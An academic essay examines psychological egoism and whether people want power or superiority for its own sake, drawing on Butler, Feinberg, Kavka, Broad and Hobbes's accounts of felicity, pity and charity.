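# Self-Interest, Happiness and the Desire for Power or Superiority as Human Motives

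## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. If it is true, people who keep promises, nurse the sick or risk their lives for strangers ultimately do so because they expect to benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* names Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as arguably the only major philosophers to have endorsed the view explicitly. Most others have rejected it, largely because of arguments that Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, published in 1726. It has been more widely accepted outside philosophy, as a background assumption in psychology and economics.

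A separate dispute is whether people want power and superiority over others as ends in themselves or as one means to happiness.

An answer to one of the two disputes does not settle the other, though they are easy to confuse because an ambitious person and a self-interested person look much alike from outside. Suppose that a nurse stays on after her shift only because she wants a frightened patient to be less frightened. Egoism is then false, but nothing follows about why anyone wants power. Now suppose that a manager accepts a promotion she expects to make her miserable, because a colleague would otherwise get it and rank above her. She is not trying to help anyone or to make herself happy. If people like her exist, the claim that everyone seeks only their own happiness is false even if nobody is an altruist. One can also believe both that parents love their children for the children's sake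 and that ambition is only an indirect way of seeking contentment.

### Ultimate and instrumental motives

Both disputes are about what people want for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and comes to want to go to Main Street because she believes the best place to get one is the bar there. That desire, together with her beliefs that it is raining and that her umbrella is upstairs, leads to further desires. Her desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she thinks going there will get her something else. If she learns that the bar has closed, she will stop wanting to go there but will still want coffee.

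One can also follow the chain in the other direction. Perhaps she wants the espresso so that she can stay awake in a meeting, and wants to stay awake so that she can keep her job. The chain has to stop somewhere, because otherwise it would run in a circle or go on for ever, and the desire at which it stops is an ultimate motive. Egoists and their critics can agree on all of this. Egoists also admit that people want others to do well, but they deny that this desire is ever an ultimate motive.

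Egoists claim that every ultimate motive of every person is self-interested, so a single exception refutes them. Altruists make the much weaker claim that some ultimate motives aim at another's good. Both claims could be false, because some desires aim at nobody's good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in a cathedral. He might even provide for it in his will, in which case he could not hope to enjoy it. More ordinary examples are the desires to take revenge, to do one's duty, and to see great works of art survive.

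A desire's origin is distinct from its present aim. Perhaps infants want only their own comfort, learn that kindness brings rewards, and later come to want other people's good for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), this story may be true but does not help the egoist, who would have to show that the later desire still depends on the rewards. In principle, one could test this by breaking the link between kindness and reward and seeing whether the desire fades, but evidence that it does "has not been forthcoming". The same applies to ambition. A lawyer may want a partnership at thirty for the income and still want to run the firm at seventy, when the income no longer matters to her. A person can also want something both for its own sake and for its uses, so showing that power is useful to someone does not show that they want it only for its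 uses.

### What counts as self-interest

A person's self-interest, or welfare, is whatever makes their life go well for them. Philosophers disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual answers into three families, with hybrids that combine them.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Bentham's version, the simplest, measures pleasures and pains by their duration and intensity. Hedonism in this sense is a view about what is good for people, whereas psychological hedonism is the view that people pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of pain for their own sake. Someone could accept either view and reject the other.

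Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The two views differ on a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing that they were on it. A would-be novelist on the machine has all the pleasure of having written a great novel without having written one, so on a desire theory she has not got what she wanted. The same applies to rank. A runner on the machine enjoys every sensation of winning but has beaten nobody, so a runner who would refuse to plug in for that reason wants the victory itself as well as the feeling.

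On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The form of the theory allows power to be on the list, and the same encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical critic of Aristotle who insists that a person's good consists in "pleasure, power, or honour" and does not depend on virtue. Hybrid theorists accept a list but hold that the goods on it benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

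What egoism claims depends on which of these theories we choose, as the miserable manager shows. If welfare is pleasure, she has knowingly acted against her own welfare and is a counterexample to egoism. If welfare is getting what one wants, she has benefited, because she wanted the rank and got it. If honour is on the objective list, she has secured a real part of her own good while losing another part. On a hybrid theory, the answer depends on whether the added condition is enjoyment, which she lacks, or desire, which she has. The list view also allows that she may want standing as one component of a good life, rather than as a means to happiness or a rival to it. If "happiness" is used in that wide sense, almost any ambition can count as a search for it. The dispute about ambition is more substantial when happiness means a person's own enjoyment or satisfaction over time.

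Desire theories risk making egoism true by definition. If self-interest is getting whatever one wants, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades acts in his own interest as much as one who pushes somebody else onto it, since each does what he most wants to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that egoists themselves would not welcome this, because they mean to offer an empirical theory that observation could in principle refute. Part of the problem is that "satisfaction" has two meanings. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, distinguished the fulfilment of a desire, which is only the desired thing happening, from the pleasant feeling that may or may not follow. Everyone who acts is trying to fulfil some desire, but it does not follow that everyone is seeking that feeling.

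The natural fix is to count only a person's self-regarding desires towards their welfare. A wish for my own pleasure is clearly self-regarding and a wish for your recovery clearly is not, but some desires are hard to classify. The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder give the example of wanting to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, and conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague.

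### Kinds of egoism

Psychological egoism describes what motivates people. Ethical egoists hold that a person morally ought to do whatever most advances their own interest. Rational egoists hold the same view about what a person ought to do, using "ought" in a sense that is not limited to morality.

The descriptive claim is stronger than it looks, because egoists, as Feinberg states their view, hold that people are capable of nothing else. But it is otherwise milder than its reputation. It does not make everyone selfish, since a person who takes a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody acts for her own benefit, and no one would call her selfish. Nor does it imply that people are good at looking after themselves. Someone who weakly takes another drink may still be aiming at his own welfare and failing to achieve it. It also need not imply that anyone is a hypocrite. In *Of Self-love*,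 the Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished the crude opinion that all friendship is a cheat from the philosophers' theory that even sincere friendship is a form of self-love that the friend himself doesn't recognize. He rejected both, but he noted that Epicurus and Hobbes had lived decently while holding the second.

Biologists also use "altruism" in a sense that is easily mistaken for the philosophers' one. To them, an organism acts altruistically when it lowers its own reproductive fitness and raises another's, which a creature with no mind could do. A mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's own sake is an altruist in the psychological sense but usually not in the biological one, since she is helping her own descendants. Evolutionary theory alone therefore does not settle whether people are ever altruistic in the psychological sense.

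Egoists disagree about how many ultimate motives there are. Psychological hedonists recognise only the desire for one's own pleasure and freedom from pain, a view Feinberg cautiously attributes to Bentham. Pluralistic egoists recognise several self-centred motives, and might list pleasure, power and rank. Whether pluralists are still egoists depends on how egoism is defined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires an egoistic desire to concern one's own benefit and nobody else's. Feinberg is less strict and lists power beside pleasure and happiness among the things a selfish man may ultimately care about. An ambitious person who wants power for its own sake, and would want it even if it made her less happy, is a counterexample to psychological hedonism. She is also a counterexample to the strict form of egoism, unless power is itself part of her welfare, but her motive supports the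 pluralist view.

In 1986 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a weaker claim, called predominant egoism. He held that people do act unselfishly, but only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the beneficiaries are family, friends or favourite causes. The soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does not refute this, because Kavka allowed for exceptions. But anyone who falls back on predominant egoism has given up the claim that acting for another's sake is impossible.

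### Power, power over others and superiority

Power in the broad sense is a present means to whatever one may want later. For example, someone with ten thousand pounds in savings can pay for a course, a move to another city or three months without work, and need not have decided which. The money doesn't give her control over anyone, and it remains useful even if her neighbours have as much.

Power over others is the kind of power that involves controlling people. For example, the head of an office with a staff of twenty can decide what they work on and when they go home. Unlike the power that comes from savings, this kind requires someone to control.

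Superiority means ranking above others in some respect, and it does not require power over them. The winner of a race is superior to the other runners in speed but cannot give them orders. A runner can improve her time and still drop back if the others improve more, or move up without running any faster if the favourite falls. Someone who wants to be first, rather than just fast, therefore has a reason to welcome other people's failures.

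A promotion usually brings a higher salary, a larger staff and a better title, so competing for promotions does not show which of these people want. Cases where someone has one of these goods without the others are more useful. A ceremonial monarch has the highest rank but very little power, while a trusted private secretary may have low rank but a lot of power.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell drew a related distinction in his Nobel lecture of December 11, 1950, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, where he listed acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power as four separate desires that keep people active after they have had enough to eat. He thought that many people prefer glory to power, but that Napoleon, though not without vanity, chose power when he had to choose. When the Prussian commander Blücher saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814, he called him a fool for having all that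 and running after Moscow. This anecdote cannot establish what Napoleon wanted for its own sake. By glory Russell meant being admired, which is not quite the same as being ahead of others. Hobbes used the word differently, for the pleasure of thinking one's own power greater than a rival's.

### Four positions

We now have two yes-or-no questions: does anyone want another person's good for its own sake, and does anyone want power or rank for its own sake? The possible answers combine into four positions. The last column applies each position to a doctor who wants to run her hospital.

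| Position | Others' good for its own sake? | Power or rank for its own sake? | Why the doctor wants the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reduces to happiness | No | No | She expects to be happier in it |
| All ultimate motives concern oneself, but there are several | No | Yes | She expects to enjoy it, and she wants to be in charge |
| People care for others; power and rank serve happiness | Yes | No | She wants patients to do well, and she expects the standing to make her happy |
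| People care for others and also want power or rank as such | Yes | Yes | She wants patients to do well, and she wants to be in charge |

Hume held the view in the bottom row, at least about power. He wrote that some passions drive people towards fame, power or vengeance "without any regard to interest", and that the enjoyment comes afterwards, because they already wanted these things, so a man without ambition would get no pleasure from power. Someone who has enjoyed power may then pursue it for the sake of happiness as well. Hume asked why anyone who accepts this about ambition and revenge should deny it about friendship. His argument is a particular problem for the pluralistic egoist, who already accepts that people can want something other than their own pleasure for its own sake and has to explain why they could never want another person's good in the same way.

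## The case that every ultimate motive is self-interested

Hobbes and Bentham mostly assumed that people seek only their own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither argued for this much, so later writers, many of them critics, have had to put the case together. Feinberg noted that egoists seldom produce experiments or surveys, although they mean their theory to describe what people are like. Egoists usually argue that people always do what they most want, that apparently unselfish acts often turn out to have selfish motives, that we learn to care about others through reward and punishment, and that a theory with one kind of motive is simpler than one with many. They also appeal to the pleasure people feel on getting what they want, which Butler answered by distinguishing self-love from particular desires.

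### Doing what one most wants

The argument that people always do what they most want has three premises:

1. Whenever people act intentionally, they do what they most want to do.
2. Anyone who does what they most want is trying to satisfy a desire of their own.
3. Anyone who is trying to satisfy a desire of their own is seeking something for themselves.

If all three are true, everybody is always seeking something for themselves.

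Whether people always do what they most want depends on what "want" means. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby does not want to get up in the ordinary sense, since he would much rather sleep. The premise is true only if "want" covers whatever moves a person to act, including a sense of duty, and most philosophers would accept it in that sense. But in that sense the father may want something for the baby and nothing for himself, so the third premise is false.

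Feinberg traced the mistake to a truism. All my motives are mine by definition, but that doesn't determine what I am trying to get. The egoist has to show that all my motives are selfish. If having a motive of one's own were enough to make an act selfish, an unselfish act would have to have no motive at all. Moran (2025), in a lecture on Butler, distinguishes the subject of a desire, who is the person who has it, from its object, which is what it aims at. When a father wants his baby to be comfortable, he is the subject of the desire and the baby's comfort is its object. Moran thinks that philosophers tend to look at an agent from outside, as someone acting on a desire, and then assume that the agent sees himself the same way, when the father is in fact thinking about the baby.

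Egoists could save the argument by defining self-interest as getting whatever one most wants. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades would then be acting in his own interest, and so would one who pushes a comrade onto it, runs away, or stays at his post because he was ordered to. Nothing a soldier could do on purpose would count against this form of egoism, so it does not help us predict what any soldier will do.

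This definition also fails to separate selfish people from unselfish ones. We ordinarily think that the man who pushed his comrade was selfish and the man who jumped was not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that egoism so defined makes them equally selfish. An egoist might reply that ordinary opinion is wrong, but one man still most wanted his comrades to live, and the other most wanted to live himself. We ordinarily use the word "selfish" to mark that difference. The original question was whether anyone is ever like the man who jumped, and calling both men self-interested does not answer it.

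### Hidden motives

An egoist who wants to say something informative about the man who jumped has to name a particular benefit the man was after. The usual candidate is freedom from guilt. Perhaps he believed he could not live with himself if he let the others die, and preferred a quick death to years of remorse. He would probably deny this if we could ask him, but he might be lying or deceiving himself.

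Unlike the definition, this is a real hypothesis about the soldier, and it could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if an account fits some cases, that gives us no reason to think it fits all of them. It also suggests that guilt may presuppose a desire to do what is right, because someone without that desire would have nothing to feel guilty about. I think the point about guilt is weaker than it looks, because a strict upbringing could leave someone with a dread of guilt that he wants only to escape, much as a person may dread spiders without believing they are dangerous. But the egoist would still have to show that every soldier who does this is such a person.

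The guilt story is one application of a general argument. Many acts that look unselfish turn out to have selfish motives, and people often hide those motives even from themselves, so perhaps all the others do too. Feinberg accepted both premises. He agreed that people speak of virtue or duty when they want admiration or the pleasure of a good conscience, and that philanthropists may want gratitude. He conceded that an egoist who argues this way makes no logical mistake, but he objected that a claim about every act of every person needs a great deal of evidence, which he did not think anyone had.

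The evidence would also have to rule out mixed motives. Fieser (2001), in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, describes Nasir Sobhani, a barber in Australia who spends his one day off each week giving free haircuts to homeless people. Sobhani used to be a drug addict, so the haircuts might be his way of coming to terms with his past, but he could also want the people he helps to be better off for their own sake. Finding a selfish motive does not show that it was the only one, and egoism is false if even one of his ultimate motives aims at somebody else's good.

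The way egoists count cases is also a problem. If a donor stops giving when the charity stops printing donors' names, we might infer that he wanted publicity. Another donor might carry on giving anonymously, which suggests that publicity was not her motive, and a fair count has to include her. An egoist who insists that she must have some better-hidden selfish motive is using egoism to interpret the cases that were supposed to support it.

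A hidden motive need not be selfish. An heir might give his whole inheritance to a hospital so that his brother will never get any of it. His hidden motive is spite, and acting on it leaves him poorer. Feinberg thought that people had sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to help them. He credited Butler with being the first to notice that malice is not self-interested, and reported that Butler regretted that people are not more selfish.

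A story about Abraham Lincoln shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a single act is selfish. Lincoln was supposedly telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men are selfish in doing good when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning. He stopped the coach, lifted the piglets out, and explained that this was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg, who thought the story might be apocryphal, asked how the rescue could have given Lincoln peace of mind if he did not already care about the pigs.

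A noise can distress people who do not care about its source, as a car alarm does. But if only the noise had troubled Lincoln, he could have driven on out of earshot. He expected to go on thinking about the sow, which is easier to understand if he cared about her. An egoist can still say that he acted only to stop himself from thinking about her. To test this, we would need to know whether he would still have got out of the coach if he could have forgotten her at once. Daniel Batson's experiments gave people who felt empathy for someone in need roughly this kind of easy way out.

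Psychological hedonists hold the narrower view that both Lincoln and the soldier ultimately wanted only pleasure or relief from pain. Feinberg pointed out that "pleasure" can mean either a kind of sensation, such as the warmth of a bath, or the satisfaction of getting what one wants. If hedonists mean sensations, their theory is testable and false. Feinberg cited the Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves on German tanks, plainly not in search of pleasant sensations. If hedonists mean satisfaction, their theory is circular. If people desire only the satisfaction of their desires, and those desires are themselves only for satisfaction, we never learn what would satisfy them.

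Feinberg concluded that hedonism is untenable on either reading, but peace of mind doesn't fit neatly under either. It is not a bodily sensation, and someone can want to stop feeling guilty without wanting satisfaction in general. So his dilemma doesn't refute the guilt hypothesis, and we can learn how often that hypothesis is true only from evidence about what people do when they can escape guilt in other ways.

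### Learning through reward and punishment

Some egoists appeal to how children learn to behave. Children learn to share, apologise and tell the truth because parents and teachers reward them when they do and punish them when they don't. These egoists infer that children care about others only as a way of getting rewards and avoiding punishment, and that the same is true of adults, who learned in the same way.

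The premise about children is too strong. Some children sometimes need punishing before they will be kind, but it does not follow that all kindness begins this way. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2007), cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help a person they believe to be in need. Children that young are unlikely to have learned that helping brings rewards. An egoist could reply that babies are born expecting to benefit from helping, so the finding does not show that their ultimate motive is altruistic. But the finding does count against the claim that we all acquire our concern for others through reward and punishment.

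Even if we first came to care about others because helping them brought us rewards, the egoist's conclusion would not follow, because how a desire began does not determine what it aims at now. To find out what a desire aims at, we should ask what would fulfil it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades might never have come to care about them if helping people had not once brought him praise. But his desire is fulfilled if they survive, even if nobody ever praises him.

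Feinberg thought that the facts about moral education counted against the view that every ultimate motive is self-interested. If a child believes that the only reasons to be good are to avoid punishment and win a good reputation, nothing will stop him from doing wrong when he is sure that nobody will find out. On Feinberg's view, moral education succeeds when it produces people who do the right thing just because it is right. Educators hope for such people, but that does not prove they exist. One way to look for them is to see what people do when they are confident that nobody is watching.

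### Simplicity

Fieser attributes an argument from simplicity to Hobbes, while admitting that Hobbes never quite gives it:

1. If one principle adequately explains something, we should reject a second principle as unnecessary.
2. Self-interested motives alone can adequately explain behaviour that seems altruistic.
3. So we should reject altruistic motives.

It is easy to explain actions as self-interested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of working hard to win the boss's favour, returning a wallet to avoid a pang of guilt, and saying thank you for a meal to avoid seeming rude. Fieser adds that we could easily explain mercy, solidarity and compassion in the same way.

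A self-interested explanation can be easy to produce without being adequate. We could also invent altruistic explanations for selfish behaviour, and say that the miser is saving for his grandchildren and the bully is toughening up his victims. An adequate explanation has to fit the facts at least as well as its rivals, for example by correctly predicting when people will stop helping. So the premise that self-interest adequately explains behaviour already assumes most of what the egoist is trying to prove. Simplicity might decide between two theories that fit all the evidence equally well, but we would have to look at the evidence first. Hume thought that egoism rested on little more than the love of simplicity, which he blamed for "much false reasoning in philosophy".

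Egoism may not be the simpler theory. It assumes fewer kinds of motive, but it often has to attribute more beliefs to people. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it. A defender of altruism can say that she wanted the owner to have his money back and believed that returning the wallet would achieve this. The egoist says that she wanted to avoid feeling guilty, expected to feel guilty if she kept the wallet, and believed that returning it was the best way to prevent this.

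Simplicity also does not favour self-interest over other single motives. A theory that people only want to outrank each other, or only want power, has just one motive too. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, suggests that egoism fits our usual theories of human behaviour in a way that altruism does not. That may explain why self-interest has so often seemed the natural default, and why people ask for proof of altruism and not of egoism, but it is not evidence for egoism.

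### Weaker versions

Kavka's predominant egoism is much easier to defend than the view that every ultimate motive is self-interested. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and that when they do, they mostly sacrifice little or act for those close to them. The Seven Pillars Institute's glossary entry *Predominant Egoism* also draws from his essay "The Reconciliation Project" the principle that until people reach a desirable level of security and welfare, their concern for themselves tends to override their other motives.

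Kavka's concession that unselfish action is possible matters to moral philosophers because, as Fieser explains, they commonly follow Immanuel Kant in holding that we have a duty to do only what we are able to do. Morality could therefore never require anyone to act solely for another's sake if egoism were true. Predominant egoism leaves room for such a requirement, although we should not expect people to comply very often.

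If people often made large sacrifices to help strangers, that would count against Kavka's view, particularly if the helpers were themselves poor or in danger, because he expects such people to put themselves first. Parents are a more everyday difficulty, since many of them do things for their children's sake several times a day, too often to count as rare. Kavka could reply that most of these acts require little sacrifice or also benefit the parent, but that reply depends heavily on how we measure what parents give up to raise a child.

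Mercer (2001), in *In Defence Of Weak Psychological Egoism*, argues for a weaker form of egoism that still applies to everyone. Strong egoists hold that people always intend to achieve some self-regarding end when they act, while Mercer holds only that they always expect to achieve one. William James used an ocean liner to make this point about pleasure. The captain expects to burn coal all the way across the Atlantic, but that is not the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, a nurse who stays late with a frightened patient may expect to feel better when he calms down, but still be staying for his sake.

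Expectations of this kind are common. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, remarks that Mother Teresa presumably enjoyed looking after the poor and would have been miserable organizing corporate takeovers, whereas J. Paul Getty, Jr. would have been miserable caring for lepers. But Mercer has given up the claim that every ultimate motive is self-interested, and his view is compatible with a good deal of altruism.

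He thinks we should accept it anyway, because we cannot understand why a consideration moved someone until we find a self-regarding end that she associated with acting on it. I doubt this. If a woman fetched a doctor because a man was in pain, we already understand why she did it, and learning that she would otherwise have felt bad doesn't help us understand it much better.

Mercer agrees that his view must ultimately be tested against evidence. A person who acted on purpose while expecting to achieve nothing for himself would be a counterexample, and the soldier on the grenade may be one if he expected to die at once. Mercer could say that the soldier expected to live up to his own ideals. But if acting on any ideal counts as achieving a self-regarding end, weak egoism becomes almost as hard to refute as the definition under which the two soldiers were equally selfish.

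The English philosopher C. D. Broad described a pluralistic form of egoism in "Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives", an essay in a 1952 collection. He saw that an egoist need not be a hedonist, and he listed the desire for power over others as a self-regarding desire separate from the desire for one's own happiness. He did not defend egoism, because he thought Butler had already refuted it.

This version has more than one ultimate aim, so it loses most of the appeal to simplicity. But it is compatible with one of Feinberg's main arguments against hedonism. Feinberg imagined a man called Jones who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport or other people and wants only to be happy. Jones is almost certain to fail, because happy people are those who care about other things for their own sake. Since some people are happy, Feinberg inferred that they must have ultimate desires for things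 other than happiness. His examples of such things include power and victory in competitions as well as service to others. If some people are happy because they wanted power for its own sake and got it, hedonism is false, but pluralistic egoism may still be true.

The pluralist also has more ways to explain why people help each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who enjoys helping may be satisfying a desire for power, which she can satisfy only if she is the one who helps. We could test this by seeing how she reacts when somebody else helps first. If she is just as pleased, a desire for power does not explain why she wanted to help.

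Broad's test case was a man who does not expect to survive death and who makes a will that nobody else reads during his lifetime. He cannot hope to enjoy the results or anyone's gratitude, so his will is strong evidence against hedonism. It is weaker evidence against pluralistic egoism, because a will can be a way of controlling people. A father who leaves his daughter the house on condition that she never sells it may want power over her even though he will not be alive to enjoy it. Pluralistic egoism would have more difficulty explaining a man who left his money to strangers, with no conditions and without his name on the gift.

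## Hobbes on desire, felicity, pity and charity

Hobbes, the usual example of a psychological egoist, started from a physical account of desire and used it to define many passions, including pity and charity. He gave an early version in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640) and revised it for *Leviathan* (1651). Several of the changes bear on whether he was an egoist.

### Appetite, pleasure and good

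Hobbes thought that everything that happens in a mind is motion in a body. Suppose that a hungry man smells bread. According to the *Elements*, he comes to want it in the following way:

1. The bread acts on his nose and starts a motion that reaches his brain. This motion is the smell, which Hobbes calls a conception.
2. The motion carries on to his heart, where it meets his "vital motion", meaning the processes that keep him alive, such as his pulse and breathing.
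3. If it helps the vital motion, he feels pleasure. If it hinders the vital motion, he feels pain.
4. The same motion begins to move him towards the bread, which is appetite. A painful motion would begin to move him away, which is aversion.
5. He calls the bread good because it pleases him.

Hobbes held that pleasure, love and appetite are "divers names for divers considerations of the same thing". He also thought goodness is relative to the person. A hungry person may call the smell of bread good, while someone who has just eaten too much may find it sickening and call it bad. In Hobbes's view neither is mistaken, because nothing is simply good. He thought that even God's goodness is goodness to us.

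Some twentieth-century commentators thought this physiology committed Hobbes to egoism. Slomp's survey of the dispute, *On Benevolence and Love of Others*, cites John Watkins, who argued that only the prospect of a change in a person's own body can excite their heart, so "all motivation is essentially egocentric". David Gauthier inferred that each man seeks only to preserve and strengthen himself.

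Neither conclusion follows from the five steps. Suppose a mother hears that her son's fever has broken. The news starts a motion in her head, the motion reaches her heart, and if it helps her vital motion, she is pleased. Although these motions all occur in her own body, she is pleased by her son's recovery. Hobbes also identifies pleasure with appetite, which is awkward for anyone who reads him as a hedonist. If the mother's pleasure at the thought of her son's recovery is the same thing as her desire for it, then pleasure is not a separate end for which she wants him to recover. George Croom Robertson portrayed Hobbes as an egoist in his 1886 book on him, but denied that the egoism came from Hobbes's metaphysics.

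In *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from desire. In his account, every voluntary movement begins with a motion too small to see, which he calls endeavour, and a desire is an endeavour towards something. Pleasure is the "appearance or sense" of this motion, roughly what wanting feels like. A man calls bread good because he desires it, whereas in the *Elements* he calls it good because it pleases him.

F. S. McNeilly discussed this change in *Egoism in Hobbes* (1966). According to *On Silviya Lechner*, Lechner's reply to critics of her book *Hobbesian Internationalism*, he argued that desire in *Leviathan* comes before pleasure and is no longer an effect of perceiving an outside object. He was right about the order, but his second claim is harder to accept, since Hobbes still describes the action of an object as passing from the eyes and ears to the heart and producing appetite there. Hobbes also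 still thought that some delight accompanies every desire, but that delight need not be what the desire is for, as William James's example of the ocean liner showed.

### Felicity

Ancient philosophers placed happiness, or felicity, in a final end that would leave those who reached it wanting nothing more. Hobbes thought that no such end existed in this world, any more than Utopia did. He argued in the *Elements* that all delight is appetite, and that appetite is always for something further, so people can be content only while they are advancing towards something. Those who gain riches or honours want more of them, and those who reach the height of one kind of power pursue another. When the Roman emperors Nero and Commodus could rise no higher in rank, Nero took up music and Commodus took up gladiatorial fighting. Other people turn to games or business, and complain bitterly when they have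 nothing to do. Hobbes concluded that felicity consists "not in having prospered, but in prospering".

Hobbes probably meant only that a new desire follows each one we satisfy. We could not want everything as a means, because a chain of means has to end in something we want for itself. A man can want his dinner for its own sake even though he will want something else afterwards. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes what is good as an end from what is good as a means, so he did allow for ultimate motives, though he denied that satisfying them would ever leave us with nothing to want.

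The sixth chapter of *Leviathan* contains Hobbes's best-known definition of felicity: "Continual success in obtaining those things which a man from time to time desireth". He argues that nobody has perpetual peace of mind, because life is motion and nobody can live without desire or fear. In the eleventh chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he describes felicity as the progress of desire from one object to the next. People want to secure the means of satisfying their future desires as well as to enjoy something now, and he thinks this is also why they desire "power after power".

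In the *Elements*, Hobbes defined felicity as continual delight. His definition in *Leviathan* is closer to a desire theory of welfare, on which a manager who gets the promotion she wanted has benefited even if it makes her miserable.

In the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes claims that all voluntary actions aim at getting and securing a contented life. If he means a pleasant life, he is a hedonist. If he means a life in which people keep getting what they want, the claim is compatible with altruism, because a father who wants only that his children flourish is also seeking a contented life.

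Hobbes sounds more like a hedonist when he discusses fame after death. He admits that the dead do not enjoy praise, but he thinks it reasonable to want fame after death because people delight now in foreseeing it and the benefit it may bring their descendants. He could say the same of Broad's man with the secret will, who enjoys thinking about the bequest while he is alive. But it is hard to see why the thought would delight the man unless he already wanted his heirs to have the money.

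Most commentators think that felicity, for Hobbes, depends on whatever each person happens to desire. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* argues instead that human beings are by nature rational and curious, so progress in the pleasures of the mind is an objective part of their happiness. Hobbes thought that the pleasure of curiosity outlasts any bodily pleasure, and he called people who live for food and ease dull. But he also said that such people take less delight in thoughts of honour, which suggests that different things make them happy, not that they are unhappy.

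The article also addresses how people could be wrong about their own happiness if it depends only on their desires. Hobbes answered that good things are often linked in a chain to bad ones, as the pleasures of sin are to punishment, and that someone who does not look far enough ahead may choose a chain that is mostly bad.

### Pity

Hobbes based his account of pity and charity on a claim about expectation. He argued in chapter 8 of the *Elements* that anyone who expects a future pleasure must believe they have some power to obtain it. Since he thought the passions of the mind concern the future, he explained most of them, including glory, as thoughts about one's own power or weakness.

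Hobbes defined pity as "imagination or fiction of future calamity to ourselves", which we form when we see someone else suffer. On this definition, a woman who watches her neighbour's house burn down is upset because she imagines her own house burning in the future.

Hobbes supported the definition with observations about whom we pity. He thought we pity the innocent more than the guilty because what happens to an innocent man could happen to anyone, whereas we cannot easily imagine being punished for great crimes. People who think a misfortune could not happen to them feel less pity for its victims. He could also explain why we pity those we love. We think they deserve good things, so their misfortunes seem undeserved and therefore more like something that might happen to us.

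Some of Hobbes's own cases do not fit the theory well. He remarked that women pity any handsome man on his way to the gallows, because they like him and so think he does not deserve to hang. Their liking for him seems enough to explain their pity, without any fear that they will be hanged themselves. He also said that people who watch from the shore as a ship struggles in a storm enjoy the novelty and the thought of their own safety, but also feel pity. If pity were the thought that the same thing will happen to them, remembering that they are safe ought to weaken it. Hobbes could reply that they are safe only for today, though many of them may never intend to go to sea. The theory also has trouble explaining how an adult can pity a baby with an illness that only babies get.

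In *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that "Grief for the calamity of another is pity", and that it arises from imagining a similar calamity happening to oneself. This thought now causes the pity, but the grief is for the other person. The woman may still need to imagine losing her own house before she can feel sorry for her neighbour, but her sorrow is for the neighbour's loss.

Hobbes defined cruelty as indifference to other people's suffering and attributed it to confidence in one's own good fortune. He wrote that he could not conceive of anyone taking pleasure in others' great harms "without other end of his own". This can be read as applying a general rule that people care about others only for some purpose of their own. But he did not restrict benevolence in the same way in that chapter, so he may have meant to rule out only malice for its own sake.

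The biographer John Aubrey recorded that Hobbes once gave sixpence to an infirm old man in the Strand, and that a clergyman, Jasper Mayne, asked whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said that he would, because the old man's misery pained him, and the alms that relieved the old man "doth also ease me". Slomp uses the story to illustrate what Hume called the "philosophical chemistry" by which Hobbes turned friendship into self-love. But the story, like Lincoln's explanation for saving the piglets, leaves open whether Hobbes wanted the old man to be better off or only wanted to stop feeling bad. The word "also" suggests that he noticed both effects.

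### Charity

In the *Elements*, Hobbes wrote that a man can have no greater proof of his own power than finding that he can satisfy other people's desires as well as his own, and that charity consists in this thought. He counted as charity both parents' affection for their children and the help that people give to those who attach themselves to them. On this account, a man who pays for his nephew's education enjoys the evidence that he has the power to provide for someone besides himself.

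The uncle could have learned of his power from his bank balance, without giving his nephew anything. Hobbes has a partial answer to this objection. He held that we know our power by the actions that proceed from it, so paying the fees is better evidence than being able to pay them. But the uncle would get equally good evidence by paying for anyone's education, or by buying himself a ship. To explain why he chose his nephew, it seems we must add that he cares how his nephew gets on.

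Hobbes did not count help for strangers as charity. He thought people give to strangers either to gain their friendship, by a kind of contract, or to secure peace, because they are afraid. As Aubrey tells it, the sixpence Hobbes gave an old man in the Strand fits neither description. Hobbes said he gave it out of pity, so even on his own theory there must be at least one other reason for giving to strangers.

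Hobbes was equally suspicious of Socrates, whose love for young men Plato had presented as a desire to pass on wisdom. He asked why, in that case, the wise should be more charitable to the beautiful than to others, and concluded that the motive was probably sensual. If someone's help depends on the recipient's looks, we have some reason to doubt that he wants only to teach, although teaching may still be one of his motives.

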